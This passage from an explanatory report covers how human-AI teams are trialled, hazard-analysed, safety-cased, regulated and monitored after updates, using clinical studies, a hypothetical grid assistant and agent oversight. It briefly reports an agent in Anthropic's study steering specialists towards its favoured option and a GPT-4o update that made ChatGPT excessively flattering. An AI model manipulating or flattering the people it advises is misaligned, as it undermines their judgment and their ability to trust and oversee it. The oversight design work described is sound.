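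Finally, the organisation subtracts 1.645 standard errors from each average gain and keeps the team only if both results still exceed the minimum. With enough tasks, the chance of wrongly declaring that the team beats both alternatives is then at most about 5%, even if the pilot was misleading.

### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

Khosravi and Huo first checked whether the choice of baseline matters in practice. They reanalysed 8,723 judgments from two reader studies, the radiologist dataset by Moehring and colleagues and a study of melanoma diagnosis. They scored each probability given by a clinician or AI as 1 minus the squared error, so a doctor who gives an 80% chance of a disease that is present scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The table shows the difference in average score between clinicians with AI and each alternative. Designs 2 and 3 are experimental arrangements in the radiologist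 data.

| Setting | Judgments | Compared with clinicians alone | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-rays, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI advice | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
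| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone in all six settings. Two of the gains over clinicians alone, both for X-rays with patient history, are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that the teams did worse than the AI alone is stronger, because the difference is at least 1.9 standard errors in every setting. These are reader studies in which some clinicians saw the same case more than once, and clinicians might do better with real patients.

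CentaurEval, a coding benchmark, had the opposite result. The AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The benchmark is designed to test collaboration, so its results show that synergy is possible on suitable problems but not how common it is. It reports only overall scores, so Khosravi and Huo could not use it to test their method.

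The researchers tested the method mainly on simulated tasks, where they knew the true gains. They compared it mainly with Neyman allocation, a standard method that replays tasks with unpredictable results and low costs but doesn't account for how close each gain is to the required minimum. The first three rows of the table show how often each method correctly identified the team as better than both alternatives, and the last row shows how often it did so wrongly.

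| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain much harder to establish | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| The same, with human replays costing five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Both gains similarly hard to establish | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Team no better than the human | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

TEAM-DESIGN did worse than Neyman allocation when the two gains were similarly hard to establish. Neither comparison needed favouring in that case, but errors in the pilot could make TEAM-DESIGN favour one anyway. It also had no advantage with only 1,000 tasks, which were too few for any method to be reliable.

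Khosravi and Huo ran another test on the real X-ray data, after shifting the average scores so that the team's gain over the AI was positive but small. With a fifth of the full replay budget, the typical error in estimating that gain was 0.0104 with TEAM-DESIGN and 0.0157 with Neyman allocation. The gain was only 0.01, so even the better estimate was too rough to support a decision. They also compared the two methods across 36 combinations of budget and minimum replay probability. TEAM-DESIGN led to the conclusion that the team beat both alternatives more often than Neyman allocation did in only 10 of them, and less often in 25.

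### How many tasks a trial needs

The same paper gives a formula for the number of tasks that is enough to establish both gains:

*n* ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (Δ − δ)²

Δ is the true gain, δ is the required minimum, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimated gain across tasks. The organisation calculates *n* for each comparison and uses the larger number. For a 5% chance of a false claim, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting both gains, each comparison can have a 10% chance of missing its gain, so z₂ is 1.282. (z₁ + z₂)² is then about 8.56.

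When every task gets both replays and each result is either right or wrong, σ is about 0.5 if the team and the baseline differ on a quarter of tasks. With δ = 0, detecting a gain of five percentage points (0.05) then requires 8.56 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 860 tasks.

| Smaller of the two gains | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 214 |
| 5 percentage points | 860 |
| 2 percentage points | 5,350 |
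| 1 percentage point | 21,400 |

Halving the gain a trial must detect quadruples the number of tasks it needs. If a team beats people by five points but the AI by only one, a trial needs about 21,400 tasks to show that the team beats both. A trial that compared the team only with people would need far fewer. This is one reason studies often establish augmentation without settling whether there is synergy.

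Replaying fewer tasks saves little human work unless the prediction model is accurate. Suppose the model's average squared error is 0.2 and people replay one task in five. The variance of each estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.25 − 0.2 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.05, so detecting a five-point gain takes about 3,600 tasks and 720 human replays. That is only 140 fewer replays than before, with four times as many team tasks. This is worthwhile if the team handles thousands of tasks a week anyway, but not if the researchers have to arrange each one. With an average squared error of 0.1, detecting the same gain takes about 2,230 tasks and 445 replays.

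The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is unrealistic when a few clinicians judge them all. Applying the multiplier from the Kenyan trial raises the number of tasks from 860 to about 1,290.

These numbers apply to the average gain across all tasks. To study a rare kind of case with the same precision, such as the 1% on which an AI is confidently wrong, researchers need about 860 cases of that kind. Finding that many would require collecting about 86,000 ordinary cases, so in practice researchers have to select or create the rare cases, as Morey and colleagues did for their study of nurses.

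## Safety assurance before and after deployment

A trial measures how a team performs with particular cases, people, software and workload. Someone must then decide whether the team may handle real cases, and be able to defend that decision if a patient dies or a city loses power. Safety engineers start preparing for this decision at the design stage, when they work out how the team could cause harm and therefore what to test. Later they use the test results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

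### Hazard analysis of a grid operator's assistant

In a hazard analysis, engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before it is built. With traditional methods, they work out what happens if a valve sticks or a sensor fails. But a human-AI team can fail even when every part works as designed, for example when a recommendation arrives too late for the operator to check it. In December 2025, Larwood and colleagues published a five-step framework for finding such failures. The example below applies it to a hypothetical AI that advises a power-grid operator on which switching actions to take.

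Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 12 minutes. The AI recommends opening a circuit breaker at a substation, which would push some of the power onto other lines. The operator can accept this or choose another action.

Analysts begin by drawing the activity as a diagram with a column for each team member. The members repeatedly observe, interpret, decide and act, often at very different speeds from each other. On the power grid, the AI reads measurements, predicts power flows, ranks the possible actions and displays the best one. The operator sees the alarm, reads the recommendation, tries it in a simulator, decides, and sends the command.

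The second step is to mark every arrow that crosses from one column to the other, such as the one from the AI's recommendation to the operator's screen. For each arrow, the analysts then go through a standard list of questions. Several concern the AI's output:

- How often is it acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can a tiny change in the input change it completely?
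- Does it show how certain it is?
- Does it get worse gradually, or suddenly, near the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

Others concern the operator, who might use the output as the designer intended, rely on it for something else, or ignore it. In the fourth step, the analysts use the general answers to identify failures that could happen in this particular job.

| AI failure | What the operator sees | Could the operator notice and act in time? | Possible remedy |
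|---|---|---|---|
| The action would overload a second line | A plausible recommendation | Yes, if there is time for a simulation | Run the simulation automatically and show the result |
| The recommendation flips when measurements fluctuate | A new recommendation every few minutes | The operator would notice, but might run out of time | Keep a recommendation unless another is clearly better |
| A storm has disabled more lines than in any training case | A normal recommendation with no warning | Only by knowing the AI's limits | Warn the operator, or withhold the advice |
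| The data show an open breaker as closed | A normal recommendation | No, because the simulator uses the same data | Confirm the breaker's position from another source |

The second row depends on a time budget. Suppose the AI needs 1 minute to produce a recommendation, and the operator needs 2 minutes to read it, 4 to simulate it and 2 to carry it out. The total is 9 minutes, which leaves 3 before the line disconnects. If the recommendation changes just as the simulation ends, reading and simulating the new one adds 6 minutes, for a total of 15, which is too late. An operator who knows this may skip the second simulation, so an AI that changes its recommendation too readily can lead to switching that hasn't been simulated, even if each recommendation is reasonable.

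Finally, the analysts trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate this with a fictional AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based the example on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. In such an emergency, a recommendation that the controller can't understand quickly wastes time. After several such experiences, the controller may ignore the AI even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it.

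The framework does not estimate how likely any failure is, and analysts can use it to find only the hazards they can imagine. Larwood and colleagues, who work for the engineering company Synoptix, did not test whether analysts find more hazards with the framework than without it. They intend it to supplement established safety methods. It is still useful early on, because adding a second source of breaker data is much cheaper before the control room is built.

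### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In a safety case, the main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as a trial, a calculation or a maintenance record. The case also lists its assumptions so that a reviewer can see what would make it invalid.

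For the grid assistant, the main claim might be that, in a named control room with two trained operators on every shift, harmful switching actions will be no more frequent than they are today. If the trial covered only day shifts, the evidence doesn't support using the assistant at night, but the company could deploy it during the day while collecting more evidence. A safety case can therefore lead to a restricted deployment, whereas a single pass mark would only allow or forbid deployment.

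If the safety argument relies on a person to catch the AI's errors, it also needs evidence of how well that person catches them. A training certificate is weak evidence. A better test is to show operators the failures from the hazard analysis and count how many they catch, then repeat the test after they have used the AI for a year, since their skills may fade. By the rule of three, operators would have to catch all of about 60 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 95% of errors. Workload should be measured on difficult shifts as well as ordinary ones, because the AI is most likely to encounter unfamiliar conditions in a storm, when the operator is also handling several faults and phone calls.

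The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of misjudging how long people need to intervene. An automatic system called MCAS, which used no AI, could wrongly push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor failed. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and counter this within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement without simulating the failed sensor, which also set off several other alerts. Two crashes killed 346 people. A safety case should therefore use intervention times measured alongside the other failures and alerts that would occur at the same time, and consider the slowest operators as well as the average.

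The person's check also has to be independent of the AI's errors. Suppose the assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a year, of which 4 would cause harm, and operators catch 95% of bad recommendations in tests. If they catch the same share in service, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. But if 2 of the 4 come from wrong breaker data that also feed the operator's simulator, the operator can't catch those, and the expected number rises to 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1 a year, about ten times as many. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the same problem when they checked their autopilot against the GPS receiver that was giving it wrong positions.

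Safety cases can fail because the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Outsiders can help protect against this by looking for evidence against the safety case's main claim, using test cases that the developers have never seen.

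### Aviation, medicine and defence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written some of the most detailed guidance on human-AI teams. Its concept paper distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI follows a fixed division of tasks to help users reach their own goals, from collaboration, in which the human and the AI pursue a shared goal and can change the division of tasks as they work. An AI that sets up an aircraft for landing would be cooperating, while a virtual co-pilot would be collaborating.

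Several of EASA's objectives match the questions in a hazard analysis. If procedures require a second check of an AI's decision, the AI should request it early enough for the user to intervene. The system should also warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to respond. When a user under pressure is following a poor plan, a collaborating AI should propose a better one and explain why it is better. This could help people who have fixed on one solution, but in Anthropic's study an agent could persuade specialists towards whichever option it favoured, so developers should also test what happens when the AI argues for the worse plan.

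The objectives mostly describe what the AI should be able to do. The objective on second checks sets no minimum time for intervening and no share of errors that users must catch, so each applicant must propose both. The paper also notes that EU rules for air traffic management contain no human-factors requirements for equipment design, which leaves controllers with less protection than pilots.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests asking applicants whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also suggests that tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This exemption is reasonable if the verification actually meets that standard, but it gives companies a reason to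 overstate how independent their checkers are.

EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. According to the Halldale trade article *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would ban safety-related AI from learning while in service. Companies would have to train updates separately, document each change and monitor performance. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers and objects to rules that might give AI even limited authority.

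For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed in 2021 that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not only on the model. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess the risks of user error, including when the device has a fault. It also treats missing or unclear information as a risk, because a doctor may not realise that the software works badly for one subtype of a disease. The manufacturer should state such limits and, if users can adjust the device's sensitivity, show them the current setting. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the draft also explains how and when the performance of the "human-device team" should affect study design.

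The FDA addresses its guidance to manufacturers, but a hospital decides how many patients each nurse watches and how long a radiologist spends on a scan. A device can therefore pass a well-designed study and then be used on a ward with half the staff the study had. How to monitor devices after deployment is also unsettled. The FDA has asked the public what should trigger a reassessment after a device's performance declines and how human-AI interaction should affect design and training, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

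The US Department of Defense buys systems as well as setting rules for them, so it can require tests before it pays. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) requires testers to evaluate the AI model, its interaction with other components, and the human-machine team, and to continue testing once the system is in use. They must assess the consequences of errors and workload, and may measure operators' mental and physical state. They also need independent test data that the developers never receive, including examples unlike the training data. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the department's test procedures for them are not yet mature.

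The department has separate guidebooks for developmental testing, which happens earlier. One of them, DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls tests of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust critical to avoiding expensive redesign. Another, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months later, says the department's models and measures of human-machine teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures of a system may not correspond to how well it performs in operations.

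| Sector | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Early guidance, March 2024 |
| Aviation | EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| Aviation | EASA specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025 |
| Medicine | FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft, January 2025 |
| Medicine | FDA guidance on planned updates | Final but non-binding, December 2024; new version August 2025 |
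| Defence | DoD manual on operational testing | In effect since December 2024 |
| Defence | DoD guidebooks on developmental testing | Advice, February and September 2025 |

Of these documents, only the defence manual imposes requirements now. The proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to more advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Halldale quotes a flight school's head of training, who says that EASA expects no approvals of AI that cooperates or collaborates with people before 2035.

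### Why validation expires

A test result applies to the team as it was when tested. Operators soon learn which advice to check and which to accept, and months without an error can make them check less. Staff leave, and their replacements may never have done the job without the AI. A manager who sees that the system works well may cut the second operator from the night shift, although the safety case assumed two. A company that retests only after software updates would miss all of these changes.

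People can also change the AI's data. CONCERN's score depends on nurses' charting, so the same score could mean something different if nurses started to rely on the icon and charted less, or if the hospital introduced software that writes notes for them.

Updates to the AI create another problem, because experienced users have learned where the old version fails. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 switching recommendations, 200 of them during storms, and gets all the storm cases wrong and everything else right. Its operators have noticed this, so they check every storm recommendation, catch 90% of the errors, and accept all other recommendations unchecked. The company then installs an update that fixes 130 of the 200 storm errors but introduces 80 new errors in calm weather.

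| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors in storms | 200 | 70 |
| AI errors in calm weather | 0 | 80 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Errors that operators miss | 20 | 87 |
| Team's accuracy | 98% | 91.3% |

The update raises the AI's accuracy by 5 percentage points but lowers the team's by 6.7. Operators still catch 63 of the 70 errors in storms, but they have no reason to look for the 80 new errors in calm weather. If they kept their old habits, the update would help the team only if it made fewer than 13 new errors in calm weather.

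Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019. In an online game, people decided whether to accept an AI's advice and learned from feedback when it was likely to be wrong. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. Teams did worse if the new AI made errors in situations where people had learned to trust the old one.

The researchers measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the grid example this is 720 out of 800, or 90%, so an update can do damage even when its compatibility seems high. They also retrained models on more data for three real prediction tasks (reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital). Ordinary retraining improved the models but introduced many new errors. Adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right made updates more compatible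 but sometimes less accurate.

The game was much simpler than a control room, and its players had learned a clear rule about when the AI failed. Real users may have only a vague idea of an AI's weaknesses, in which case an update would upset their expectations less. They may also adapt if somebody tells them what has changed. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is in hospitals or control rooms. Few researchers are studying such changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 mainly concerned whether a system stays valid, compared with 105 on its behaviour in tests.

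### Releasing and monitoring an update

Before releasing an update, a company can run both versions on last year's cases and list those that only the old version got right. This takes little effort, requires no participants, and would have revealed the 80 new errors in the grid example. If the new errors have something in common, operators can learn what to look for; otherwise, the company may do better to fix the update first.

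The FDA allows manufacturers of AI devices to get approval for some updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the latest version of the guidance to 18 August 2025. Such plans let patients benefit from improvements sooner, but they protect the human-AI team only if the tests cover how people use the device. A manufacturer that tests updates only on stored scans would approve a more accurate version even if it misled users.

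In a staged release, the company starts with one ward or control room while the others keep the old version, which limits the harm and lets the company compare the two versions. The company also needs a stopping rule that specifies in advance what result will make it withdraw the update, because people who have spent months on it will find reasons to continue. Withdrawal has to be quick. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Automated tests and a trial with some users had given good results, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off.

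A company can use planted errors to set a rule for stopping a release. Suppose operators normally catch 90% of planted errors, and the company plants 20 each month. If it stops the release whenever operators miss five or more, it has about a 95% chance of reacting in a month when the catch rate has fallen to 60%. The chance of a false alarm is 4% in a normal month, but the chance of at least one over a year of normal months is about 41%. Raising the limit to six misses cuts the yearly figure to about 13% and still gives an 87% chance of detecting the fall each month. In a live control room, the software must also block the command if an operator accepts a planted error. If that block could fail, a simulator is safer.

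Override logs are easier to collect, since the software can record every recommendation and what the operator did. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. A falling override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking. If operators override less but still catch as many of the planted errors, the AI has probably improved. If they also catch fewer, the company should find out why before it extends the release.

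A good safety case makes it unnecessary to retest everything after every change, which would be too expensive. If it records the software version, staffing and conditions behind each piece of evidence, engineers can see which claims a change affects. A new screen layout might require a new test of how quickly operators notice a warning, but not of the AI's forecasts. Removing the second night operator would affect every claim about workload and time. Engineers should also repeat some tests on a schedule, because people's habits change without a formal change request.

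### Agents that act between checks

These methods work best when the AI makes one recommendation at a time. An agent might instead inspect the grid, run simulations, message a repair crew and open several breakers before a person looks at the result. Mirto and colleagues list ways that such agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing. The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions, failures often come from how steps combine, and instructions such as "escalate appropriately" are too vague to test as written. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, so testers can try only a small sample.

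Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time. Suppose a person reviews every ten steps and sends faulty work back, and the agent then corrects it. The success rate rises to about 95% if the person catches 90% of the faulty batches, but only to about 71% if the person catches 30%. Reviewing ten steps is harder than reviewing one, and an early mistake may be hard to notice when nine sensible steps build on it.

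A review every ten steps also comes too late if the third step cuts power to a hospital. Designers can instead base checks on the consequences of each action, letting the agent run simulations freely but making it stop for approval before it opens a breaker. The operator should see current data at that point, because the fourth switching action may no longer be safe an hour after the operator approved the whole plan. Mirto and colleagues similarly recommend testable limits on what an agent may do alone, tests that search for harmful sequences, monitoring while the agent runs, and records that an auditor can follow.

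The researchers synthesized these recommendations themselves and partly invented their examples from medicine, industry and transport. In their survey, they counted papers without judging the papers' quality, and one person did all the screening. The survey supports the view that methods for long-running agents are scarce, but it doesn't show that the proposed methods work.

The official rules are even further behind. The defence manual excludes generative AI, including agents built on language models, and EASA's 2026 paper still lists large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion. An organisation that wants to use such an agent for high-stakes work today will therefore have to write much of its own standard. It can start by letting the agent take a small set of reversible actions on its own and requiring a person's approval for everything else. It can then add an action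 to the set only after logs and tests with planted errors show that people catch the agent's mistakes in time.
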